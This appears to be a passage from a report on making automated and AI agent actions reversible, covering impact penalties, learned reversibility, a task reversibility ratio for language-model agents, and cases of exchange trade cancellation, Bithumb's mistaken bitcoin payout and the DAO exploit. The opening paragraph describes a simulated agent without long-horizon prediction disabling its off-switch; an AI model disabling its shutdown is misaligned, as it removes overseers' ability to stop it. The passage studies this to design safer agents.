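The AUP agent in the table could predict the next nine steps perfectly. A version without that ability disabled the off-switch because it compared acting now with doing nothing for only one step, after which it could still have disabled the switch. With a discount of 0.996, the goal of staying on had a value of 250 if the agent disabled the switch at once and 249 if it waited a step, so the penalty for disabling it was 1 instead of 250.

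Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. Their results therefore support those two choices more than the switch from states to goals. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can discourage an agent from making changes that people would welcome.

### Learning which steps have a way back

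Both penalties need a good model of what the agent's actions will do. Other researchers have tried to learn reversibility from experience.

A robot practising a task has to start again after each attempt, and usually a person puts everything back. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained simulated robots to do this themselves. Each robot learned two policies, or rules for choosing actions: a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that returns to the start. An action by the forward policy goes ahead only if

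*Q*_reset(*s*, *a*) > *Q*_min

If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, *Q*_reset is the estimated probability of getting back to the start. With *Q*_min at 0.4, the robot would not take an action that left it a 30% chance of return. Instead, the reset policy would take over and steer it back toward the start. As the reset policy improves, the robot can go further.

If the reset policy still fails after a set number of attempts, the robot calls for a "hard" reset, which a person would have to perform on a real robot. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without making the task take longer. A simulated arm that pushed a puck learned more slowly than with ordinary training but reached the same reward with half as many hard resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward,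 probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

Eysenbach and colleagues reported medians over only the runs that solved the task, though in most experiments every run did. They also acknowledged that an agent can't learn to avoid a danger until it has met that danger or a similar one. This does no harm in a simulator, but an agent learning to make bank payments this way would have to lose some money first.

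Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimated reversibility from the order in which things happen. A plate is always whole before it is broken, but a door can be open before it is shut or shut before it is open. The team trained a program to predict which of two moments in an agent's experience came first. The change between them is probably irreversible if the program can always tell, and the agent can probably go back if the program does no better than chance. People don't need to label the data because the recordings already contain the order. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that this approach is appealing because judging reversibility directly takes a working knowledge of the environment's physics, which a standard agent does not have.

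Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimate either to discourage irreversible steps while an agent explored or to block them outright. They tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player can get boxes permanently stuck. In simpler synthetic tasks, they reported that agents never failed and caused no side effects, even without access to the reward. But the estimate depends on what the agent has seen. If the agent has opened a certain door but never shut it, opening the door will look irreversible.

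Later work has kept the aim and changed the method:

- *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise states with no way back, so that the agent can call a person instead of struggling on. It uses some yes-or-no labels about reversibility, and *When to Ask for Help* reports significantly fewer interventions than earlier methods that used none.
- *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the order-based method for looking only a fixed distance ahead and for applying one threshold to every situation. It keeps a running estimate of how often the agent gets back within a chosen number of steps, and adds an explicit rollback during training.
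- *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to other ways of scoring an action and adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent runs.

Researchers are still working on how agents can learn without someone to reset them. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (September 2026) proposes a benchmark for this problem and cites both the reset policy and the order-based method.

### Objections and replies

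A penalty that compares the world with a baseline can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so if the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent avoids a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. A database would make a similar mistake if it overwrote Ann's later deposit by restoring her old balance, because it would undo another person's legitimate change as if it were damage.

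The obvious alternative, comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted, creates a different problem. In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With one common form of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

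Turner and colleagues solve this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step alone, an approach Krakovna and colleagues adopted in a modified form. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that will break two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the method has to predict what would happen later both if the agent acts and if it does nothing.

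Even so, doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline but admit that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for an agent halfway through moving a company's files, since stopping could lose data.

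The penalties also reflect little of the harm that reversible actions can do. With γ at 1, relative reachability does not penalise an agent for turning off a building's heating overnight, because the agent can turn it on again. Setting γ below 1 adds a small penalty for the time needed to reverse the change, and AUP penalises the change in either direction, but neither penalty depends much on how cold the residents got. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. Eysenbach and colleagues similarly suggest penalising a reset more heavily after a broken wine glass than after a misplaced block. These changes would help, but people would again have to tell the agent what matters, which the general penalties were meant to avoid.

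Some useful actions are irreversible. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a strict rule against irreversible steps would stop it from making one, however much anyone wanted it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. The agent's behavior then depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any other goal. When λ was very small, side effects returned. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

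*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* offers a more systematic answer, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee would suit an agent that makes thousands of small refunds, but it would be less reassuring for one that could delete a company's only copy of its records, since a low rate still allows one such deletion.

A penalty can cover only the effects that the agent's model contains, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which means a trillion pairs in a world with a million states. Krakovna and colleagues say this is impractical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a representative sample of states. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few extra goals related to the task might be enough.

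Neither suggestion would have helped with the misdirected job offer. If the agent's model covers nothing beyond the mail server, it represents sending the offer as a change to one folder and leaves out the applicant's resignation. The learned methods have the same gap because they estimate reversibility from what the agent observes. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a real robot would have to use noisy sensors to judge whether it had returned to the start. An agent could likewise find its files unchanged and wrongly infer that nothing else had changed.

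### A ratio for a whole task

Some work on language-model agents starts from the tools an agent can use instead of the states it can reach, as *POLAR* does when it scores a possible undo sequence by its weakest step. Zhai and colleagues extend this approach to a whole task. Besides their reversible, compensable and irreversible classes, they have one for tools that leave the world unchanged, which they call idempotent. The reversibility ratio of task *T* is then

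ρ(*T*) = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools available for the task

Suppose a travel agent has eight tools. Three look up flights, hotels and visa rules, and three draft an itinerary, a packing list and an expense report. Of the other two, one books a flight, which the agent can cancel for a fee, and one makes a final payment. Counting the six tools that look things up or write drafts, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75.

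The name "idempotent" is slightly misleading. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of deleting a file. The ratio therefore makes sense only with the stricter requirement that the tool changes nothing.

Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that cause an unavoidable loss if the user changes the instructions. For a ratio of 0.75 and twelve steps, that is three actions. But the ratio is calculated from the agent's set of tools, regardless of how often it uses each one. The travel agent could spend all twelve steps searching, or make twelve payments. The estimate holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. Even then, an action causes a loss only if it conflicts with the new instructions.

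The same paper gives a rule for how far to go back when instructions change. Suppose an agent has emailed guests a proposal for an indoor dinner, and the user now wants an outdoor barbecue. The agent should return to the point just before its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new plan, keep everything before that point, and compensate for what came after. Zhai and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest point to return to under three assumptions:

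- The work so far fits the new instructions as long as every compensable or irreversible action in it does.
- Going further back never makes compensation cheaper.
- Going further back never wastes less work.

They call the first a reasonable approximation because an agent can usually redo its reasoning from earlier results, but it could fail if a colleague had already copied a draft that the agent classed as reversible. The second could fail if a supplier charged less to cancel several bookings together, though this did not happen with their simulated tools.

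The proof also compares only rollbacks to earlier points, each of which undoes everything done since. If the agent booked a suitable photographer after sending the proposal, following the rule would cancel that booking too. Withdrawing only the proposal might be better, but the proof doesn't cover that option.

Zhai and colleagues tested the ratio with DeepSeek-V3, a language model, on simulated planning tasks. A separate AI judge graded the results from 1 to 5. The table compares an agent that knew the final instructions from the start with one that had to roll back partway through.

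| Reversibility ratio | Knew from the start | Rolled back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.89 | 3.70 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 3.83 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 3.52 | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 0.44 |

Zhai and colleagues say that the gap narrows as the ratio rises, and they report a gap of 0.87 at the lowest ratio. The scores in their table give a gap of 0.44 there, and the widest gap is at a ratio of 0.75. These scores support a difference between tasks with only harmless or reversible tools and all other tasks, but not a steady trend. The agent that knew the instructions from the start also did worse at lower ratios, although it had nothing to undo, so those tasks were probably harder for other reasons too.

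The timing of the change in instructions may matter more than the ratio. In a further 8,400 runs, a scripted program replaced the language model. When the change came before any compensable or irreversible action, the earlier steps could be undone without penalty. When it came after all those actions, every method, including starting again from scratch, scored between 2.89 and 3.11. This supports leaving bookings and payments until last, which the ratio doesn't reflect because it doesn't depend on the order of steps.

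## Trade cancellation on exchanges

Exchanges were cancelling mistaken trades by automated trading systems long before anyone built AI agents. Regulators and courts have examined several of these cases in detail, including which trades the exchanges cancelled, which they let stand and who bore the loss.

A share trade is easier to undo than most actions an automated system can take, because at first it is only an agreement to exchange shares for money.

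### How an exchange voids a trade

US stock exchanges usually void a trade as follows:

1. A broker who received a bad price asks for a review, or the exchange starts one itself.
2. An official finds the trade in the exchange's records and compares its price with a reference price, usually the last sale before the trouble began.
3. If the gap is large enough under the rules, the official declares the trade void and notifies both sides.
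4. The exchange removes the trade from the published record of prices, and no shares or money change hands.

Smaller trading venues have similar rules. Under CODA Markets' *Clearly Erroneous Trade Policy*, an officer reviews the disputed trade. If it was a clear error, the venue removes it from the Consolidated Tape, the shared public record of US share trades.

An exchange can cancel trades partly because it knows who traded, at least down to the broker, and partly because both halves of each trade are in one central record. The High Court's *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2023) describes this arrangement for industrial metals in London. A clearing house, LME Clear, is the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller, so it can cancel a sale and the matching purchase together.

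Trades also settle, meaning the shares and money change hands, some time after they are agreed. US share trades took three business days to settle in 2010 and have taken one since May 2024. If the exchange voids a trade within hours, there is usually nothing to return. After settlement, someone would have to take the shares and money back out of the accounts that received them, and the owners might already have moved both.

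Finally, everyone who trades has accepted the rules in advance. The High Court explains that the London Metal Exchange's rules bind traders only by contract. Members agree to them on joining and must include them in their contracts with clients, so an investment fund that never deals with the exchange directly still accepts its power to cancel trades. Under Instinet's *Clearly Erroneous Transaction Policy*, using the company's trading system counts as acceptance. However, Instinet can't rule on orders it has passed to another exchange and can only ask that exchange for a decision.

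The applicant who received the stray job offer had accepted no such rules.

### 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by more than 5% within five minutes and then quickly recovered. Some securities fell almost to nothing. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, had traded at nearly $40 shortly before, then dropped from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds.

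Five days later, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, told Congress that the penny prices came from "stub quotes" (Schapiro, 2010, *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*). These are placeholder offers, such as an offer to buy at a penny, that firms don't expect anyone to accept. When the serious buyers had gone, automatic orders to sell at the best available price reached the placeholders. Some came from investors who had left instructions to sell if the price fell to a certain level. Schapiro thought human involvement would probably have prevented the trades.

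As the markets closed, exchange officials agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at prices 60% or more away from the last trade at or before 2:40. In a preliminary report later that month, staff of the SEC (2010) and the US futures regulator counted 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities. More than two-thirds of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which are investment funds whose shares trade like a company's. About 2,400 of the cancelled trades were priced at least 60% too high.

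Suppose a stock last traded at $40 before 2:40. A price 60% lower is $16, so a sale at $16 was void and the seller kept her shares. A sale at $17 stood. Someone who sold 100 shares at $17 received $1,700 for shares that had been worth $4,000 a few minutes earlier. If she had received a dollar less for each share, the exchange would have cancelled the sale and she would have lost nothing. (A press release from the SEC (2010) put the line at "more than 60 percent", but the preliminary report includes 60% itself.)

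Many sellers' trades were not cancelled because their prices were not far enough below the 2:40 price. According to the preliminary report's figures, about 87,000 trades in those twenty minutes took place at between 10% and 60% below the 2:40 price, about six times as many as at even lower prices.

Nobody trading at 2:46 could have known what threshold the exchanges would set for cancelling trades. The exchanges' rules set a guideline of 10% for events involving five or more securities but let officials choose a higher figure. For an ordinary error in one or a few stocks, officials typically chose 10% to 20%. BATS, one of the exchanges, later said the announcement was delayed because the exchanges needed time to agree on a percentage.

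The number of cancellations also depended on how each exchange handled the fall. Nasdaq cancelled 12,306 trades, while NYSE cancelled none. The SEC staff thought the likely explanation was NYSE's practice of slowing trading in a stock whose price moves too far. Some people, however, blamed this practice for sending orders to other exchanges, where prices then fell further.

### Thresholds set in advance

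In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that removed much of the exchanges' discretion over cancelling trades. *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) describes how the rules worked alongside new circuit breakers, which at first covered the shares in the S&P 500 index. If the price of one of these stocks moved 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it paused. A few trades could still go through before every exchange had stopped, so exchanges compared those trades with the price that had triggered the pause to decide whether to cancel them.

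| Situation | Distance from the reference price at which a trade was void |
|---|---|
| Pause in a stock priced at $25 or less | 10% or more |
| Pause in a stock priced between $25 and $50 | 5% or more |
| Pause in a stock priced above $50 | 3% or more |
| No pause, 5 to 19 securities affected | 10% or more |
| No pause, 20 or more securities affected | 30% or more |

Suppose the $40 stock falls to $36 and triggers a pause. A trade at $34.20 or below, which is 5 per cent or more under $36, is void. The sale at $17 would now be void, while a sale at $35 would stand. A seller would lose less than $5.80 a share on any trade that stood, compared with up to almost $24 in May.

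The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body, objected that the new reference price would let too many bad trades stand. Someone who sold at $34.21 would have received over 14% less than the price before the fall, and the trade would not have been cancelled. The SEC replied that cancelling a trade was an extreme step, appropriate only when the price was so far from the market that the people trading should have realised something was wrong.

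The rules also limited when an exchange could depart from the thresholds because of a malfunction. The malfunction had to be in the exchange's own system, not a trader's. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the exchange also had to act promptly, generally within 30 minutes of detecting the error.

### Price bands

Several firms that commented on the 2010 rules wanted exchanges to prevent bad trades. GETCO, a trading firm, predicted that price limits like those in futures markets "would virtually eliminate clearly erroneous trades".

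US stock exchanges introduced price limits in 2013, under the Limit Up-Limit Down plan. Data feeds now publish the lowest and highest permitted price for each stock, based on its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the limits are 5% above and below that average for most of the day. If the average is $40, the stock cannot trade below $38 on any exchange. Trading pauses if the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds.

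With the bands in place, exchanges had less need to cancel trades. In 2022 they adopted permanent rules under which a trade made during normal hours generally stands if the bands were working. They can still cancel a trade that a fault allowed to execute outside the bands. This happened with the Berkshire Hathaway trades in June 2024, when the faulty software update affected the published bands.

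For a seller, a price band is better than a cancellation because there is no bad trade to reverse and nobody has relied on one. But a band can also block trades at prices people want. When the London Metal Exchange's system rejects an order outside its band, the member can contact the exchange and confirm that the price is intentional.

### What cancellation leaves behind

Cancelling a trade doesn't undo what either side did next. Suppose a trader buys 100 shares of the $40 stock at $16 during the fall. A few minutes later, she sells 100 shares on another exchange at $38 and expects a profit of $2,200. That evening, the first exchange voids her purchase. Her sale stands because $38 is far from the cancellation threshold.

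She has sold 100 shares that she doesn't own. If the stock is back at $40, she must spend $4,000 to buy the shares she sold for $3,800. Her profit of $2,200 becomes a loss of $200, although she made no mistake.

The same thing can happen to a trader who hedges by taking a second position to protect herself if the first loses money. If the exchange cancels one position, she is left with the other and the risk she was trying to avoid. This is close to phantom compensation, with the leftover position corresponding to the supplier's steel.

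Four firms, including GETCO, raised the problem of uncertainty over trade cancellations with the SEC in 2010. GETCO argued that this uncertainty does the most harm when markets are already volatile. Firms may stop trading until they know what they own, just when the market needs buyers. Or they may rush to hedge positions they may not have.

The four firms wanted exchanges to correct the price of a bad trade and let the trade stand. If the exchange changed the purchase price from $16 to $36, the trader would still have the shares she needed to cover her resale, and she would make $200. The original seller would receive $3,600 instead of $1,600. But the trader never agreed to pay $36 and might not have bought at that price. The seller might also prefer to get the shares back.

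Some futures exchanges have kept the option to either adjust the price of a trade or cancel it. Draths, the vice president and secretary of one exchange, submitted a policy to the US futures regulator that lets staff do either. Staff can act when someone has misused the electronic trading system or the system is defective, and the disruption to the market makes it necessary. The policy also recognises that traders have legitimate reasons to expect a completed trade to stand.

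### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders by mistake, which severely tested the new thresholds. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to an update of the software Knight used to route its customers' orders to exchanges.

The software ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused a setting that had once switched this function on, so orders with that setting activated it again. The function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in the software without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending orders after the original ones had been filled.

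Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the problem before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading had begun, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This rollback spread the error, because those servers then began using the old function as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost over $460 million.

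Most of Knight's trades stood. Under the 2010 rules, when an event affected 20 or more securities, trades could be cancelled only if the price had moved by at least 30%. NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved at least that far from the opening. The SEC identified 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half the trading, but even a 25% move was below the threshold. The malfunction that caused the trades was not grounds for cancelling them either, because it was in Knight's own system.

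In 2010 Knight had opposed fixed percentages and asked for a more flexible approach based on principles. Flexibility might have saved it some money in 2012, but at the expense of the people on the other side of its trades. Many of them had traded at prices that looked normal and had no reason to suspect an error. According to the SEC, the error gave some other traders better prices than they would otherwise have got and others worse ones. Cancelling the trades would have meant unwinding all of this across 154 stocks.

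The loss pushed Knight Capital to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC fined Knight for lacking the safeguards it required of brokers with direct access to exchanges. For example, Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

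### Nickel on the London Metal Exchange

In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled trades that the sellers had intended to make. The price of nickel for delivery in three months rose by 69% on 7 March and by more than 100% early the next morning, according to Freshfields' *The English Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of LME nickel crisis claims*. The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15 am. Around noon, it announced that it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion.

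The exchange chose these trades by time, not by how far their prices were from a reference. Its main concern was what would happen to other members if the prices stood. A trader who has promised to deliver nickel at an old, lower price loses money as the price rises. The clearing house then demands more margin (money or other collateral to cover the possible loss), often within an hour. A member who can't pay defaults, and the clearing house has to deal with that member's positions. This can push the price up further and lead to more margin demands and defaults.

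Two groups of sellers took the LME to court. Funds run by the investment firm Elliott claimed about $456 million in lost profits, and the trading firm Jane Street claimed about $15 million. The LME relied on a rule that let it cancel any trade when it considered this appropriate. European legislation also requires exchanges to be able to cancel trades "in exceptional cases".

The High Court ruled for the LME in November 2023. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024, as Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) reports. Letting the trades stand would have created a real risk of a "death spiral" in the metals market, according to the ruling quoted in Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*.

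The appeal judges accepted part of Elliott's argument. Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that they regarded Elliott's rights under the cancelled trades as property, which human rights law protects. But the LME's power to cancel had limited those rights from the start, so the exchange did not infringe them by cancelling the trades.

The LME won in court, but in March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, fined it £9.2 million because its systems and controls could not cope with severe market stress. Only relatively junior operational staff were on duty overnight as the price climbed. The fine was not for the cancellation, and it did not restore the sellers' profits.

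### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, could technically reverse trades but had no legal right to do so. The dispute began after a routine password change on 13 April 2017 led to trades at about 250 times the market price (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020).

Quoine's trading program placed most of the standing offers on the exchange, using prices from other exchanges. After the password change, an oversight left the program unable to fetch those prices, and it stopped placing offers to trade ether for bitcoin. By 19 April, few offers remained. Quoine's software then miscalculated the finances of two customers who had borrowed ether and began buying ether at any available price to close their positions.

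B2C2, a trading company, had its own automated program on the exchange. Its programmer had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, in case the list of offers was ever empty and the program had no price to work from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's software accepted offers at or just below the fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

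The exchange settled the trades automatically and left the two customers with negative bitcoin balances. The next day, Quoine's chief technical officer learned of the trades and cancelled them, with strong encouragement from one of those customers. Quoine reversed the entries in all three accounts.

B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's terms stated that filled orders were "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a separate risk statement on its website, which said it might cancel a trade made at an "aberrant value". The trial judge held that this statement was not part of the contract, and the appeal court agreed that Quoine had no contractual right to cancel. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four appeal judges upheld Quoine's liability for reversing the trades.

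Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, this depended partly on whether the other side knew of the mistake. No person at B2C2 had made the trades, so the court looked at what the programmer had known. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* summarises the test as whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of this. The court considered his knowledge up to the moment of each trade, not just when he wrote the program. The trial judge had found that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running. The choice was opportunistic, since B2C2 would profit if the unlikely happened, but not sinister.

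The court considered it important that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Agents built on language models are often less predictable, and their developers may have little idea what deals they will make. It would be harder to settle a dispute over such an agent's trades by asking what the programmer knew.

The wrongful cancellation was itself hard to undo. B2C2 asked the trial judge to order Quoine to restore the bitcoin, but he refused because bitcoin's price had risen so much since the trades that the order would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. That left damages, which were to be decided at a later hearing.

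Under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, Quoine had a full record of the earlier balances and could restore them, but it lacked the authority to do so. One sentence in its contract, like the one in the LME's rules, might have changed the result.

### Finality against fairness

Finality, the point after which the rules no longer let anyone cancel a trade, protects people who act on the trade, such as by reselling what they bought, hedging it or using it to meet another obligation. Jane Street made this argument after losing in the High Court, in a statement reported by Tobin and Desai (2023) in *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*. The firm said that market participants should be confident that exchanges will respect trades made in good faith, and that any cancellation should follow rigorous analysis.

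Letting trades stand can also help the market in a crash. Someone who buys while others are selling takes a risk and may help stop the fall. Buyers are less likely to take that risk if the exchange may later cancel the trade because the price was too low. They would have to return the shares if the price recovered, and would probably keep them if it did not.

Supporters of finality also argue that it makes firms careful, because they pay for their own errors. The threat of losses was not enough to make Knight careful. The 2010 thresholds had been in force for almost two years, so the firm had good reason to expect that most of its mistaken trades would stand, yet it did not require a second technician to check the update. Its losses may have taught other firms to be more careful. It was also fairer for Knight to pay than for its trading partners, who could not have prevented the error.

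The case for cancellation is strongest when the price alone shows that something has gone wrong. If a $40 share sells for a penny, letting the trade stand gives the buyer a windfall that took no skill, at the seller's expense. The seller may be a small investor whose automatic order was matched with a placeholder quote. Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge in the Quoine appeal, similarly thought that the law should allow a court to set aside trades that any reasonable trader would at once have recognised as a fundamental error.

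Letting a trade stand may also harm people who had no part in it. The LME's members faced margin calls because of prices that other people had agreed. The exchange argued that it cancelled the trades to protect the survival of the market, and the sellers who lost their profits had made no error. Cancelling trades for this reason is harder to defend as fair between buyer and seller, but the courts accepted it as a reason to use a power that the sellers had agreed to.

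The power to cancel trades also needs some protection against self-interest. Quoine ran the exchange, traded on it and had lent ether to the two customers whose losses it reversed. Elliott complained that an internal LME report, which the exchange disclosed late, described potential conflicts of interest there. The published percentage thresholds in the US rules help because they give officials less opportunity to favour one side. They are less useful in an emergency that nobody planned for, such as the nickel case.

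The speed of cancellation matters whichever side is right, because people rely more heavily on a trade as time passes. Some of the nickel trades were twelve hours old when the LME cancelled them. A seller who had traded just after midnight could have spent the morning making other deals that depended on that sale.

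## Case reports from payments, software updates and public benefits

When an exchange voids a trade, it follows rules that both sides accepted beforehand. Most mistakes by automated systems happen where nobody has written such rules. The four cases below start with an error that stayed mostly inside one company's books and end with one that affected hundreds of thousands of households.

### Bithumb

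Bithumb is South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. On the evening of 6 February 2026, it meant to share about 620,000 won, a little over US$400, among 249 winners of a promotion. According to Financial News' *Bithumb mobilizes to recover mistakenly paid Bitcoin* (2026), the payment was entered in bitcoin instead of won. The winners received 620,000 bitcoin, worth more than US$40 billion.

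Bithumb did not have the 620,000 bitcoin it credited by mistake. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* explains that such an exchange records customers' balances in its own database and does not move coins on the bitcoin network each time customers trade. In the third quarter of 2025, Bithumb held 175 bitcoin of its own and 42,619 for its customers, but its system did not block payouts larger than its holdings. Its chief executive told parliament that a system upgrade had left out the step requiring several people to approve a payment. According to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026), he agreed that the system could in theory have credited 10 million bitcoin.

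The same arrangement made most of the error easy to reverse. The extra coins existed only in Bithumb's database, so the company could delete them without anyone's help as long as they were still in the winners' accounts. According to Bithumb's timeline, reported in Hwang's *Bithumb*, the company paid out the coins at 7 pm and noticed the error at 7:20. It began blocking the accounts at 7:35 and finished at 7:40. By then, 86 customers had sold some of the coins.

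| What happened to the coins | Amount | How Bithumb dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the winners' accounts | 618,212 bitcoin (99.7%) | It removed them from its own books |
| Sold, with the proceeds within reach | The value of about 1,660 bitcoin | It took back won and other cryptocurrencies |
| Sold, with the proceeds not recovered by early next morning | The value of about 125 bitcoin, or 13 billion won | It asked customers to pay, then sued those who refused |

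Bithumb used company assets to cover all 1,788 coins that had been sold, so its holdings again matched its customers' balances. The missing 13 billion won was harder to recover. Financial News reports that customers were thought to have withdrawn about 3 billion won to their bank accounts and spent the remaining 10 billion on other cryptocurrencies. Some had mixed the proceeds with their own money, so Bithumb could no longer correct the error by deleting an entry.

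Staff contacted the sellers one by one. Four refused to pay, and Bithumb sued them in March. By late November, it had won final judgments in three of the cases, for about 5 million, 194 million and 14.8 million won, according to 박 (2026), *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고*. The court is due to rule on the largest claim, about 430 million won, on 19 January 2027. The four claims add up to roughly 5% of the 13 billion won, so most of the rest presumably came back without a lawsuit.

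Korean law requires people to return a gain that has no legal basis and comes at someone else's expense. Bithumb had advertised prizes of 2,000 to 50,000 won, so recipients could not easily claim they thought a fortune in bitcoin was their prize. Prosecution was a weaker threat than the civil claim, because in 2021 the Supreme Court had acquitted a man who moved bitcoin sent to him by mistake. Cryptocurrency did not count as property under the Criminal Act, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Was there even a crime here?* (2026) explains.

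The form of repayment also matters. The head of Korea's Financial Supervisory Service said that customers should in principle return the coins themselves, according to 홍 (2026), in *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목*. Someone who had sold a coin at the evening's low of 81 million won might have had to pay about 104 million to replace it the next day. For a similar reason, the trial judge in the Quoine case had refused to order the return of bitcoin.

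Some customers who received none of the mistaken coins also lost money. The sudden sales pushed bitcoin's price on Bithumb down by 17%, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean crypto exchange to reimburse some users after $51b error*, and some people sold in a panic. Kim (2026), in *Bithumb ‘ghost coin’ incident happened two more times*, reports that the chief executive told parliament about 30 customers had positions closed automatically. Bithumb promised panic sellers the full difference in price plus 10%. It first estimated customers' losses at about 1 billion won, but by June it had paid about 2.5 billion in compensation, according to Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*.

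The price reached its low at around 7:30, ten minutes after Bithumb noticed the mistake and five minutes before it began blocking accounts. Regulators have since focused on this delay. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) says that three of the five main Korean exchanges compared their books with their actual coins only once every 24 hours. It requires exchanges to do so every five minutes and to halt trading automatically if the mismatch is large. The head of the Financial Supervisory Service had told parliament that even five minutes was "very long".

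### The DAO

The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, was an investment fund without managers. It was a program on Ethereum, a public ledger with identical copies on thousands of computers. According to the SEC's 2017 report, investors paid in about 12 million ether (Ethereum's currency), then worth about $150 million, in April and May 2016. In return they received tokens that let them vote on how to invest it.

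A member who wanted to leave could split off her share into a new fund, known as a child DAO. The program sent the ether first and reduced her balance afterwards. On 17 June 2016, an attacker took advantage of that order. Suppose his share was 100 ether:

1. He asks to split, and the DAO sends 100 ether to his child DAO.
2. Before the DAO reduces his balance, a program he has written asks to split again.
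3. The DAO still shows a balance of 100, so it sends another 100.
4. The cycle repeats, and the DAO records the withdrawal only when he stops.

The DAO's program ran exactly as written, but its developers had not intended it to pay the same share repeatedly. Gray's cash machine would have avoided the repeated payments because it records the debit before it releases the money.

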